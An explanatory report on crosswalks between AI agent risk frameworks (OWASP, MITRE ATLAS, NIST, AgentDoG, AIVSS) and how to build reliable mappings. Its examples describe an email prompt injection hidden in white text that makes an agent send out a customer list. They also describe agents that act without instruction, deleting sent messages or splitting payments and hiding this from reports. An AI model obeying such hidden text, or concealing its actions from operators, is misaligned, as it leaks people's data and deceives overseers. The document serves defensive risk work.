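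These 29 entries give 880 possible combinations, though many would make little sense. The labels apply to the whole run, including the tool calls in the middle. An agent can send a file to a stranger at step four and still finish with a polite and accurate reply, so a check of the final message alone would miss the problem.

The scheme also covers failures that involve no security breach. One is inefficient or wasteful execution, as when an agent completes a task correctly but at a needlessly high cost. Another is failing to act when necessary, as when an agent forgets to pay a supplier, a failure for which ATLAS would have no code.

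The dimensions are harder to keep apart than the scheme suggests. In its introduction, *AgentDoG* treats unauthorised access as a real-world consequence, but a few paragraphs later it describes it as a way that risk appears in the agent's behaviour. Some categories are also narrower than their names suggest. "Unauthorized Information Disclosure" belongs to the group of text output failures, which by definition involve no tool call, so it covers an agent that reveals a secret in a reply but not one that emails the secret as an attachment.

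The categories in OWASP's list overlap, so one event can go into several of them and two companies may count it differently. This is a problem for anyone counting incidents, but it does little harm to a developer who wants a short list of things to fix.

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

In the voluntary October 2026 document from NIST, NSA and CISA, a "control incident" requires an agent to breach the operator's policies or safeguards through significant *uninstructed* actions, meaning actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. This excludes incidents whose primary cause is prompt injection or a backdoor deliberately built into the model.

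The policies can be implicit, so the operator need not have foreseen and forbidden the exact action. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so an agent can cause a control incident by misreading its task as well as by deceiving its operator.

A footnote compares the term with NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that endanger, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, as well as violations of law or security policy. An agent's uninstructed break-in to another company's network fits both terms, because one is defined by the source of the problem and the other by what is affected. The footnote also gives examples outside cybersecurity, such as an agent that moves machinery or makes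 payments without authorisation.

The two definitions also treat narrow escapes differently. An event that "imminently jeopardizes" information counts as a cybersecurity incident even if no damage follows, while an event that almost became a control incident counts separately, as a near-miss. A company that totals both kinds of incident will therefore include some narrow escapes and leave out others.

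Journalists already use a different word, "rogue", as Townsend (2026) does when describing the agencies' document in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. The word suits an agent that acts without instruction, but Auth0's summary of ASI10 uses it for an agent that somebody has compromised. The agencies' definition excludes a compromised agent if the attacker is still giving it orders.

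### One email, two causes

Suppose a sales team has an agent that reads incoming email, searches the shared drive and sends replies with attachments. A stranger sends an email containing white text on a white background that tells the agent to reply with the company's customer list, and the agent does so.

In MITRE's ATLAS, the stranger's first step, getting the text into the inbox, is *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, which includes email among the possible routes. The white lettering is prompt obfuscation. The agent's reading of the text as a command is indirect prompt injection, and its use of the search and mail tools is tool invocation. The last step closely matches *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, in which sensitive information leaves as part of an apparently legitimate action such as sending an email.

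The agent could also use the same tools to send the same file to an outsider when there is no hidden text. For example, an ordinary customer writes to ask when an order will arrive, and the agent replies with the date and attaches the customer list, although nobody asked for it and company policy forbids sending it outside.

| Vocabulary | With the hidden instruction | Without any instruction |
|---|---|---|
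| OWASP | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack and ASI02 Tool Misuse | ASI02. Possibly ASI10 Rogue Agents |
| ATLAS | AML.T0093, T0068, T0051.001, T0053 and T0086, in the order described above | No code, because there is no adversary |
| MAESTRO | Data operations, foundation models and agent frameworks | Foundation models and agent frameworks |
| AI RMF profiles | Govern, Map, Measure and Manage | The same |
| AgentDoG: risk source | Indirect prompt injection | Inherent agent or LLM failures |
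| AgentDoG: failure mode | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action | The same |
| AgentDoG: harm | Privacy and confidentiality harm | The same |
| Control incident? | No | Yes, if the action is significant |
| Cybersecurity incident? | Yes | Yes |

A security team that reported only ATLAS codes would record the first event and miss the second, although customers' data leaked in both. A team that reported only control incidents would record only the second. The two reports would seem to describe companies with quite different problems.

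AgentDoG handles the change most neatly, because only the risk source differs. But the new label, "inherent agent or LLM failures", is broad. It covers hallucination, poor reasoning, choosing the wrong tool and misalignment with the task, so a simple mistake and a more worrying failure get the same name.

Whether ASI10 applies is a matter of judgement. The agent made one mistaken attachment and didn't hide it, which hardly fits the wording about concealment. Snyk describes the danger as a pattern of actions that may each look reasonable. ASI10 would fit much better if the agent kept sending lists to customers and left the attachments out of its daily summary.

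The word "uninstructed" is also harder to apply if the facts change slightly. Suppose the customer innocently writes, "Please send me everything you have on the Leeds account," and the agent sends other customers' records as well. The customer is neither the operator nor an adversary, so on a literal reading the agent acted uninstructed, even though the customer did ask for something. Or suppose the stranger's hidden text asks only for the customer list, and the agent also deletes the sent message from its outbox. If nobody told it to delete the message, the deletion could be a control incident within an ordinary attack. The definition applies to actions, so an investigator may have to go through the run one action at a time.

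### Differences of wording and of concept

The two versions of the email case provide a simple test of whether two labels mean the same thing. If they do, they should apply to the same cases, so a change in the facts should affect both or neither.

By this test, AgentDoG's "indirect prompt injection" and ATLAS's AML.T0051.001 differ only in wording. Both refer to malicious instructions hidden in outside content that the system reads, and removing the hidden text removes the risk. OWASP's "Memory & Context Poisoning" and ATLAS's "AI Agent Context Poisoning" are also very close in meaning. Recent US documents use a new name, "SI agents", for AI agents.

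Other pairs of terms sound alike but name different concepts. ATLAS's exfiltration and AgentDoG's privacy harm both describe the customer list leaving the company. Exfiltration is an attacker's technique, so it no longer applies in the second version, while privacy harm is a consequence and still does. "Rogue agent" and "control incident" differ over cause. If an agent is following an attacker's orders, the case is not a control incident, but on most readings the agent can still be called rogue. A MAESTRO layer is a place in the system, and an attack name can't replace it because the same attack may pass through several layers.

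A new name can also obscure a change of concept. When Galdon Clavell and colleagues renamed their entry "PII leakage" (the leakage of personal information) to "sensitive information leakage", they also broadened it. A leaked price list with no personal details would plausibly fall under only the new name.

Most of these disagreements go away if an incident report lists the cause, the attacker's technique, the place in the system and the harm separately. For the first email, the cause would be a stranger's hidden instruction, the technique would be indirect prompt injection followed by exfiltration through the mail tool, the place would be the path from the inbox through the model to that tool, and the harm would be the loss of customers' data. For the second, the cause would be the agent's own error, the attacker's technique would be "none", and the harm would be the same.

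## How is a crosswalk built, and what does each link claim?

Many crosswalks record that two entries are related but not how. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) criticize this in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), a report on how NIST wants people to build mappings. Their example links a standard's "Identity Governance" control to AC-2, the account management control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a large catalogue usually called SP 800-53. A reader can't tell from the link alone whether the two controls are equivalent, whether one helps to achieve the other, whether one is a part or a prerequisite of the other, or whether they only overlap. The link saves a little time by pointing to text worth reading, but the reader still has to study both entries to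 find out how they are related.

The terminology is also confusing, because Scarfone and colleagues use "concept crosswalk" only for a table that links items without describing how they are related, while most people call any table of links a crosswalk.

To build a crosswalk, the mapper records what the mapping is for, chooses a style of relationship, and then compares pairs of entries. This method was written for cybersecurity and privacy documents, but its developers expect it to work for other subjects.

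### Recording the purpose

Before comparing anything, the mapper writes down five assumptions: who will use the mapping, why they would want it, what types of entry it links, the direction of the links, and how exhaustive it will be. The company with the invoice agent might cover all five in one sentence, "Our security team needs to know which controls in SP 800-53 do most to reduce each risk in OWASP's agent list." This names the users and their purpose, limits the mapping to risks and controls, sets the direction from risk to control, and leaves out controls that help only slightly.

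Whoever builds a crosswalk must also choose its level of detail. SP 800-53 has 20 families of controls, and some controls have "enhancements" that strengthen them. Comparing OWASP's ten risks with the 20 families takes only 200 comparisons, but an engineer learns little from a link between a risk and the whole of "Access Control". Comparing the risks with every control and enhancement, of which there are roughly a thousand, would take about 10,000. Scarfone and colleagues warn that mapping at the lowest level can take more time than is practical and give users detail they don't want.

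They also advise against recording every faint connection. Most security controls have some bearing on most agent risks, so the table would link nearly everything to nearly everything and be useless. They recommend keeping the strongest direct relationships and putting secondary ones in a separate mapping if people need them. A missing link can then mean either that two entries are unrelated or that the mapper thought the relationship too weak to record, and a reader can only tell which from the stated assumptions.

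### Four styles of relationship

| Style | What a link means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | The entries are related in some way | Finding vulnerabilities (ID.RA-01 in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework) and assessing controls (CA-2 in SP 800-53) |
| Supportive relationship | One entry helps to achieve the other, or the two agree or conflict | A certificate authority, which issues digital credentials, supports the management of identities and credentials (PR.AA-01) |
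| Set-theory relationship | The entries share all, some or none of their content | Managing physical access to "assets" is a superset of managing physical access to "data and devices" |
| Structural relationship | One entry is part of the other in a document's own hierarchy | Subcategory DE.AE-07 of the Cybersecurity Framework is a child of category DE.AE |

A plain crosswalk suits a mapper who has little time or is linking very different types of entry. A working group can also use one as a first draft, to agree on which pairs to link before arguing about how each pair is related.

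The supportive style has more precise labels:

- **Supports:** applying A, alone or with other things, achieves B in whole or in part.
- **Is supported by:** the same relationship in the other direction.
- **Identical:** A and B have exactly the same wording.
- **Equivalent:** A and B have the same meaning in different words.
- **Contrary:** part of A contradicts part of B.

The mapper can also record that there is no relationship, or none strong enough to matter. For the first two labels, the mapper can add a property that shows whether the supporting entry, A, is necessary for the supported entry, B. "Example of" means that A is one way to achieve B, but not a necessary one. "Integral to" means that A is a necessary component of B. "Precedes" means that A must come before B but is not part of it. For the invoice agent, a register of the company's agents precedes a review of what each agent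 can access.

When NIST mapped an Identity Governance function from one of its own projects, it recorded differences between links that a bare crosswalk would have shown as the same kind. It recorded that the function supports AC-2 and is integral to it. It labelled the function's link to AC-4, the control on information flows, "precedes", because rules about where information may go depend on knowing who has which access rights.

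Set-theory relationships treat each entry as the set of things it covers. Entry A can be a subset of entry B, a superset of B, equal to B or not related to B. The fifth option is "intersects with", which in NIST's usage means that A and B overlap but each also covers something the other does not. The mapper also states the basis for the comparison, called the rationale. A *syntactic* rationale compares the entries' wording, a *semantic* one compares their meaning, and a *functional* one compares the results of carrying them out.

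The choice of rationale can change the relationship recorded between two entries. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework each have an entry on managing identities and credentials. The entries differ only in that one uses "users" where the other uses "individuals", and the last few words are in a different order. Compared syntactically, the entries intersect. Compared semantically, they are equal if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their respective documents, but if "users" is the narrower term, the entry that uses it is a subset of the other.

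Structural links are the most objective because they only copy a document's own hierarchy. They don't show whether a child entry is required for its parent or optional.

A mapper can convert most set-theory links into supportive ones. "Equal" becomes "equivalent", "subset of" becomes "supports (integral to)", and "superset of" becomes "is supported by (integral to)". "Intersects with" has no automatic conversion, because two entries can overlap whether or not one helps to achieve the other. A mapper can turn any style into a plain crosswalk by deleting the extra detail, but an expert would have to redo the comparison to recover it.

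### Comparing the pairs and publishing the result

Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to begin with a representative sample and show it to other experts. This can reveal a poor choice of purpose or style while it is still easy to change, and it reduces the influence of one person's bias. Mappers should record the reason for each link and examine pairs in both directions, because a one-way search can miss relationships. Comparing documents also exposes ambiguous or duplicated entries, which the documents' owners can address in the next edition.

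NIST publishes mappings through its *National Online Informative References Program* (OLIR), which accepts all of these styles except the structural one. Each mapping compares a *reference document* against a *focal document*, which is always a NIST publication. OLIR could therefore list a mapping between OWASP's agent risks and SP 800-53, but not a direct one between OWASP's risks and ISO/IEC 42001.

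*National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Barrett, Keller and colleagues, 2024) describes how to submit a mapping. The developer, a person or an organisation, signs a participation agreement, downloads a spreadsheet for the chosen focal document and fills it in. After the submission tool accepts the file, the developer posts it on a public website and sends it to NIST for screening. NIST then opens a 30-day public review, and the developer has another 30 days to respond to comments. If no serious problems remain, NIST lists the mapping as final. Any later version that changes or removes existing links goes through the full process again.

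NIST can give a mapping a final listing without agreeing with every link. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024), a companion guide for users, distinguishes "bilateral" mappings, whose links NIST has made or validated, from "unilateral" ones, where someone else owns the reference document and NIST has not validated the developer's assertions. OLIR has accepted a crosswalk between P-SSCRM, a framework for managing risks in software supply chains, and NIST's guidance on secure software development, according to a February announcement (P-SSCRM, 2026). That mapping is unilateral by this definition. Keller and colleagues generally prefer bilateral mappings where both kinds exist, and mappings by a document's owner over those by outsiders.

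The spreadsheet also has an optional field for the strength of a relationship, from 0 to 10:

| Relationship | Suggested strength |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10 |
| Subset, superset or intersects, and much more alike than different | 7 to 9 |
| The same three, and about as alike as different | 4 to 6 |
| The same three, and much more different than alike | 1 to 3 |
| Not related | 0 |

A narrow entry can be a subset of a very broad one and still score 2, because the two have little in common overall. The scores are judgements, and NIST prescribes no method for reaching them. One mapper could easily give a 7 where another gives a 5, so averaging scores from different mappings would be a mistake. NIST intends the score field only for documents at a similar level, such as its two frameworks, and mappers enter "N/A" for others.

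Barrett and colleagues give developers two rules for these fields that can conflict. The first is to choose the strictest rationale that applies, with syntactic the strictest. The second is to choose the rationale and relationship that give the highest strength. For the entries on "users" and "individuals", the first rule leads to a syntactic comparison and "intersects with", which scores at most 9. The second leads to a semantic comparison and "equal", which scores 10, and NIST's own mapping uses this result. Favouring the highest score also makes documents look more alike, which matters to anyone using the mapping to find gaps.

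### A full example: privilege abuse and least privilege

ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse, is the OWASP entry for agents that act with credentials or rights beyond their task. AC-6, the least-privilege control in NIST SP 800-53, limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". The two are obviously related. Given the company's stated purpose, its crosswalk should link the risk to the control, but choosing a label for that link is harder.

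A set-theory label doesn't work for the link between ASI03 and AC-6, because ASI03 covers things that go wrong and AC-6 covers things an organisation should do. The two sets share no items, so the strictly correct label would be "not related" with a strength of 0, which would hide one of the most useful links in the table.

The mapper also can't write that AC-6 "supports" ASI03, because under NIST's definition that would mean least privilege helps to achieve privilege abuse. "Contrary" doesn't fit either, because NIST uses it for elements that contradict each other. AC-6 is about preventing the abuse that ASI03 describes, and OWASP isn't recommending that abuse, so the two documents don't conflict.

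The choice of example is only part of the fault. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their styles don't cover every need, such as mapping a technology's components to threats and countermeasures. They suggest that people who need a custom style talk to NIST first. The company could reasonably define its own label, such as "partly mitigates", or restate the risk as a goal: "Agents use only the identities and rights that their tasks require." AC-6 does support that goal, and is integral to it, because nobody can keep an agent to the rights its task requires without limiting the agent's rights.

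An integral control is not necessarily sufficient. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to split an entry in a reference document if it covers more than one main topic, and ASI03 covers several. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe leaked credentials that let agents work far outside their intended scope. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* adds false identities and confused deputies, which are programs tricked into using their own rights on someone else's behalf. According to The Nexus Guard's *OWASP Just Ranked Agent Identity Abuse as the #3 Risk*, OWASP's examples also include a privileged agent that shares its full credentials with a less privileged one. The company can compare AC-6 with each case.

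| What goes wrong | How far AC-6 helps | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent inherits all of an employee's access | Directly. The agent should have only the access its task needs | Someone to decide what the task needs |
| The agent finds the finance director's login in an old email and uses it | Partly. It could keep the agent out of that mailbox, but the login gives it the director's rights | Better protection and replacement of credentials |
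| The payment agent gives its credentials to the agent that reads the mail | Partly. It limits what those credentials can do | Credentials that work for only one agent and expire quickly |
| The mail agent persuades the payment agent to pay a fraudster | Very little. The payment agent needs the right to pay suppliers | A check on each payment and on who asked for it |
| A malicious agent registers as "Admin Helper" and other agents trust it | Very little. The problem is a false identity | Proof of each agent's identity |

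The enhancements to AC-6 differ in usefulness too. AC-6(7) requires periodic reviews of privileges, which could catch an agent that has kept access from an old project. AC-6(8) prevents specified software from running with more privileges than the person who runs it. An invoice agent with all the access of the employee who runs it would satisfy AC-6(8) but not AC-6 itself, so a row that cited only AC-6(8) would miss the most common version of the problem.

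A useful record of the pair might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Focal element | SP 800-53 AC-6, Least Privilege |
| Reference element | ASI03 from OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, restated as the goal that agents use only the identities and rights their tasks require |
| Relationship | Is supported by (integral to) |
| Explanation | AC-6 limits the access an agent has, and so the damage from stolen or shared credentials. It does not establish an agent's identity or check why an agent is using a right |
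| Strength | N/A |
| Comment | Partial coverage. Also requires controls on credentials, agents' identities and individual payments |

The label is "is supported by" because relationships in the template run from the reference document to the focal document. The explanation matters most here, because without it a reader could easily take "integral" to mean that AC-6 is enough. Barrett and colleagues list the explanation field as required for supportive mappings in one part of their guide and as optional in another.

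A link between a risk and a control does not mean that they are the same thing, as AC-6's links to other risks show. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* links the control to nearly 200 techniques in an older version of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, and labels each link "Protects". If "Protects" meant "is the same as", then password guessing, wiping disks and defacing websites would all be the same attack, because AC-6 is linked to each of them.

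### What a coverage figure can hide

People often summarise a crosswalk as a percentage. Suppose the company compares OWASP's ten risks with its own controls and gets these results:

| Result | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| The linked controls address the whole risk | 3 |
| The linked controls address only part of the risk | 6 |
| No control has a link to the risk | 1 |

In this illustrative example, nine of the ten risks have a link, so the company can report 90% coverage. Only three are fully covered, which gives 30%. If the company counts each of the six partly covered risks as half, it gets (3 + 6 × ½) ÷ 10, or 60%. All three calculations are correct, but a buyer who saw only the 90% figure would probably think the company was much better protected than it is.

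The number of links to a risk doesn't show how much of the risk is covered. Suppose a risk has four parts and is linked to two controls. If both controls address parts 1 and 2, parts 3 and 4 are uncovered. If the second control addresses parts 3 and 4 instead, the whole risk is covered. Both cases have two links, so a reader can only tell them apart if the crosswalk records which parts each control addresses.

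Coverage also depends on the direction in which the crosswalk is read. The same table might link nine of ten risks to only 15 of the company's 100 controls, so coverage would be 90% of the risks but 15% of the controls. The other 85 controls may still be useful, since they may deal with fire, theft or payroll.

OLIR's "Comprehensive" field is easy to misread in a similar way. A developer enters "Yes" if every element of the reference document has a link to the focal document. A mapping of OWASP's list could get a "Yes" with ten weak links, none of which covers a whole risk. Keller and colleagues also point out that using a mapping doesn't show that an organisation complies with either document.

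### When links can be chained

If no one has mapped two documents to each other, it is natural to compare them through a third. OLIR's tool for this finds entries in two reference documents that link to the same entry in a focal document. Keller and colleagues give an example that starts with requirement 3.4.1 of SP 800-171, NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information held by outside organisations. The requirement links to CM-8, the SP 800-53 control on keeping an inventory of system components, and so do four entries in the Cybersecurity Framework.

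This narrows the analyst's reading from the whole framework to four entries, but it doesn't establish that the requirement is related to any of them. Requirement 3.4.1 covers records of systems and how they are set up. Two of the four entries are about inventories of hardware and software, which is a close fit, but another is about monitoring systems for harmful events. Keller and colleagues state that relationships inferred this way are "not considered verified nor authoritative".

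A small example proves that chains can fail completely. Let

A = {1}, B = {1, 2} and C = {2}.

Suppose A is a rule that limits what agents can access, B is a general access control that limits what both agents and employees can access, and C is a personnel policy that limits what employees can access. A is a subset of B, and B and C intersect in the ordinary mathematical sense, because both limit what employees can access. But A and C have nothing in common. Someone who follows the links from A through B to C could conclude that the personnel policy covers agents, when it doesn't mention them.

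Under NIST's stricter definition, B is a superset of C and does not "intersect with" it, because everything in C is also in B. If we add an item 3 to C, such as "train new employees", then C = {2, 3}. B and C now intersect in NIST's sense too, and A and C still share nothing.

Some combinations do allow a firm conclusion, provided that none of the sets is empty:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
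|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relationship | A has the same relationship to C as B does |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Superset | Superset | A is a superset of C |
| Subset | Not related | A and C are not related |
| Superset | Intersects | A and C overlap |
| Intersects | Subset | A and C overlap |
| Subset | Intersects | Nothing |
| Subset | Superset | Nothing |
| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing |

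The second row holds because anything in A is in B, and anything in B is in C. The fifth holds because A contains everything in B, including at least one item that is also in C. In the rows marked "Nothing", A and C might be equal, overlap or have nothing in common, so someone has to compare them directly.

Even the safe combinations require both links to use the same version of B and compatible rationales. If A and B have the same meaning but B and C only produce similar results, it doesn't follow that A and C have the same meaning. People also call entries "equal" when they are close enough for the purpose, so small differences can add up over several links. Keller and colleagues caution that even when two elements are mapped as "equal", implementing one does not imply compliance with the other.

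Among the supportive labels, "identical", "equivalent", "integral to" and "precedes" chain, which means that if A precedes B and B precedes C, then A precedes C. "Integral to" chains because a necessary part of a necessary part is itself necessary. "Supports" doesn't chain, because the help may be partial. Suppose a list of agents supports an access review, which supports a fraud investigation by showing which employees could make payments. The list of agents may contribute nothing to the investigation. "Contrary" doesn't chain either, because two rules can both contradict a third without having any particular relationship to each other. In a structural mapping, a child of a child is a more distant descendant.

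### Links that software can read

Software can search and combine thousands of links only if it can identify what each one connects. Names are unreliable for this. OWASP, for example, has two names for ASI01. OLIR requires standard identifiers for the entries in focal documents. Its users can export results as spreadsheets or as JSON, a common format for structured data. Open-source projects have their own file formats.

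A link to SP 800-53, like one to ATLAS, needs the version as well as the code. NIST issued a minor release of SP 800-53 in August 2025 that added three controls or enhancements and revised another. Each link should also have its own identifier, so that people can correct or withdraw it without losing track of earlier versions.

The Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides five terms for how a concept in one framework relates to a concept in another. The Eticas taxonomy grades its links to other frameworks similarly.

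| SKOS term | Meaning of "A [term] B" | Does it chain? |
|---|---|---|
| exactMatch | A and B are interchangeable in a wide range of uses | Yes |
| closeMatch | A and B are interchangeable in some uses | No |
| broadMatch | B is broader than A | Only in part. Software can infer that the last concept is broader than the first, but not a direct broadMatch |
| narrowMatch | B is narrower than A | Only in part, in the same way |
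| relatedMatch | A and B are associated, and neither is simply broader | No |

"A broadMatch B" means that B is the broader concept, which is easy to read backwards. Using exactMatch too freely is a more serious mistake. If someone gives ASI03 an exactMatch to AC-6, and someone else gives AC-6 an exactMatch to an access control in another standard, software will infer that the OWASP risk and the second control are interchangeable. In SKOS, closeMatch was deliberately made non-transitive to stop small errors from building up like this. A relatedMatch between ASI03 and AC-6 would be safe but no more informative than a plain crosswalk.

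An ontology, a formal description of the kinds of thing in a subject and how they relate, can express the missing relationship. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, present the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which describes AI systems, their uses and the associated risks. Its companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), supplies hierarchies of specific terms for AIRO's general categories. They drew AIRO and VAIR from the EU AI Act and from ISO and ISO/IEC standards, including ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terms.

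A W3C community group has since added both to its Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which originally covered data protection. The DPV has a relation for a measure that mitigates a risk, so the company could record AC-6 as a measure that mitigates the risk ASI03, without restating the risk as a goal.

Golpayegani and colleagues found that most collections of AI risks were available only as text in papers, not in machine-readable form. They don't count the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's spreadsheet of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks as machine-readable, because it doesn't formally define what its entries mean or how they relate. They do count the Eticas taxonomy and IBM's risk atlas, which has a category for agents.

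Keeping an ontology in line with a law takes continuing work. Golpayegani and colleagues went through seven versions of the AI Act between April 2021 and July 2024, and further amendments came into force in July 2026. The European standards that will fill in the Act's details may also use terms somewhat differently from the Act. A permanent identifier helps software recognise a term after such changes, but someone still has to check whether the term means the same thing.

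Software can catch some mistakes by itself. If an ontology includes a rule that nothing can be both a risk and a control, a program can reject an exactMatch between ASI03 and AC-6. The program cannot check whether the company actually limited the invoice agent's access.

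## What do the published agent crosswalks contain, and how reliable are they?

AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents, has at least five published crosswalks to other documents, three of them from OWASP projects. Different teams made them for different readers, so they vary a lot in detail. Some crosswalks that cover agents give a reason for each link or list what is missing, while others only pair headings. Most of their makers warn that the links are matters of judgement. Looking up the codes shows that a few links are wrong.

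### Crosswalks to AIUC-1

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published on 25 May, links the AIUC-1 standard's requirements to the ten agent risks, ASI01 to ASI10. A company with an AIUC-1 certificate can look up the risks its controls address, and a developer worried about ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse) can look up the related requirements.

The crosswalk also lists eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity, containment of agents while they run, architectural monitoring, proof of where components came from, and controls on schemas, the formats in which agents and tools exchange data. Listing these gaps explicitly is clearer than leaving out a link, which would be ambiguous. Agent identity would matter to the company with the invoice agent if its payment agent takes requests from other agents. An AIUC-1 certificate might not show that the payment agent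 can tell a genuine approval agent from a forged one.

A second crosswalk gives a different impression of how well AIUC-1 covers identity. The CSA compares AIUC-1 with its own AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 247 control objectives. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts identity among the areas that AIUC-1 covers strongly. Both crosswalks could be right, because whether a standard has a gap depends on what it is compared with. The CSA's matrix grew out of a catalogue for cloud computing, where identity mostly means user and system accounts, while OWASP's list covers agents that share credentials or impersonate each other.

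Bregkou reports how many of the 247 controls each document covers:

| Document | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 (second quarter of 2026) | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

AIUC-1 fully covers only 28% of the controls, but Bregkou rates its alignment as "High" because 97 of its 104 full gaps are deliberate. They concern subjects such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 leaves to other standards. Without those 97, AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of 150 controls, or 47%. The seven remaining gaps are more useful to a buyer than either percentage, since they include a control against prompt injection and tests of a company's response to AI incidents. All these counts are based on the CSA's own matrix, so they leave out anything that AIUC-1 has and the matrix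 lacks.

The Cloud Security Alliance invited outside peer review of an earlier version, its *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping*, until 28 December 2025.

### AIVSS and its three links per risk

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) gives weaknesses in agents a severity score from 0 to 10. With version 0.8, OWASP released a crosswalk between AIVSS and AIUC-1, meant to connect the scoring of risks with compliance work. An appendix to the same version links the ten ASI entries to the ten risks that AIVSS scores. Four of its rows are:

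| ASI entry | Primary AIVSS risk | Secondary AIVSS risks |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 (goal hijack) | Manipulation of the agent's goals or instructions | Manipulation of its memory or context; insecure interaction with critical systems |
| ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse) | Violation of access controls | Impersonation of an identity; untraceability |
| ASI09 (exploiting a person's trust) | Impersonation of an identity | Manipulation of goals or instructions; violation of access controls |
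| ASI10 (rogue agents) | Violation of access controls | Untraceability; manipulation of goals or instructions |

OWASP says the two lists don't correspond one to one. Splitting the links into primary and secondary makes the crosswalk more informative, but all ten entries have exactly one primary and two secondary links. Real overlaps are unlikely to be so even, so the mappers may have been filling in a template. Two AIVSS risks, untraceability and insecure interaction with critical systems, are never primary, so a reader who starts from either one will find only secondary links.

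Some rows fit poorly. A clerk's approval of a fraudulent payment because the agent's summary sounds confident is a case of ASI09, but it involves no impersonation. An agent that splits payments to stay under its limit, and omits this from its reports, is a case of ASI10. Each payment is within its access rights, so "untraceability" describes the problem better than the primary link does. OWASP explains that AIVSS treats a rogue agent as the result of failures in access control, traceability and goals, not as a separate vulnerability. The AIVSS report format therefore has no category for rogue agents, and an investigator has to file the event under a cause that may still be unknown.

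Misreading a link could also distort a score. AIVSS starts from a conventional technical score, B, raises it according to how agentic the system is, and then allows for safeguards:

score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy and access to tools, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. T reflects how well developed the known attacks are and is normally 0.97. M is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. Suppose a flaw in the invoice agent has B = 6 and F = 7. Without safeguards, the score is 6 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about 8.7. If the company treated a link to an AIUC-1 requirement as proof of strong safeguards, the score would drop to 5.8 even though the agent had not changed.

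### CoSAI's provisional links

The risk map from CoSAI (2025), an industry coalition on AI security, has the most candid disclaimer. On 5 November 2025, its working group finished linking 15 risks and eight controls to MITRE's ATLAS, the AI RMF, OWASP's separate Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications, and STRIDE, an older Microsoft scheme with six types of threat. The group says the links are a best effort, are not authoritative, and have not been endorsed by the owners of the other documents. An empty field means the group was unsure or found no clear match. The group asks readers to send corrections and suggests adding confidence scores later.

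Many of the links are precise and easy to check. Prompt injection maps to the ATLAS technique of the same name, AML.T0051, and "Rogue actions" maps to Excessive Agency in OWASP's LLM list. Four risks, including excessive data handling, have no direct ATLAS technique because they concern policy more than attacks.

The links to the AI RMF are much worse. CoSAI's key defines the prefix "MS" as Manage, but in NIST's codes it stands for Measure. The map links its control on application access to MS-2.11 and gives the reason as "Access controls and authentication", but Measure 2.11 is about evaluating fairness and bias. The other code in that row, GV-6.1, concerns risks from third parties. A company that followed the row could collect evidence about bias when it needed to show who can log in to its invoice agent. The map also links the cleaning of training data to MS-2.8, which is about transparency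 and accountability.

Readers can spot these mistakes without expert judgement because the AI RMF is free to read. A general warning that mappings are approximate doesn't help readers find the mistakes, since it applies equally to accurate and inaccurate rows.

FINOS, an open-source group for the financial industry, warns that the mapping from its catalogue of controls to a set of rules for detecting threats to agents is "one-way and lossy". The rules detect things close to what a control is for, so having a rule doesn't mean having the control.

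### NIST's public list

NIST lists twelve AI RMF crosswalks, none of them specific to agents. NIST made three, and INCITS, a US standards organisation, supplied three more. The rest came from organisations in Singapore, South Korea and Japan, and from Microsoft, the software trade association BSA and UC Berkeley. The newest entries date from August 2025, four months before OWASP released its agent list.

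NIST lists a crosswalk only if it links the AI RMF to a resource that anyone can use online free of charge, reflects the AI RMF accurately, and doesn't advertise a product or service. NIST staff check submissions against these conditions, but a listing is not an endorsement. The accuracy condition covers only the AI RMF, so a crosswalk that describes the other document badly could still qualify. Five of the twelve entries concern ISO standards, most of which cost money, so many readers can't check how accurately those entries describe them. It isn't obvious how those entries meet the free-access condition.

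One of them links the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 23894, a standard that gives guidance on managing AI risk. The table, which NIST hosts, has only four rows, one for each function:

| AI RMF function | Some of the linked clauses in ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|
| Govern | Leadership and commitment; integration; design; evaluation |
| Map | Defining the scope; identification of assets and their value; identification of risk sources; recording and reporting |
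| Measure | Identification of controls; risk evaluation; monitoring and review; recording and reporting |
| Manage | Implementation; risk treatment; monitoring and review; recording and reporting |

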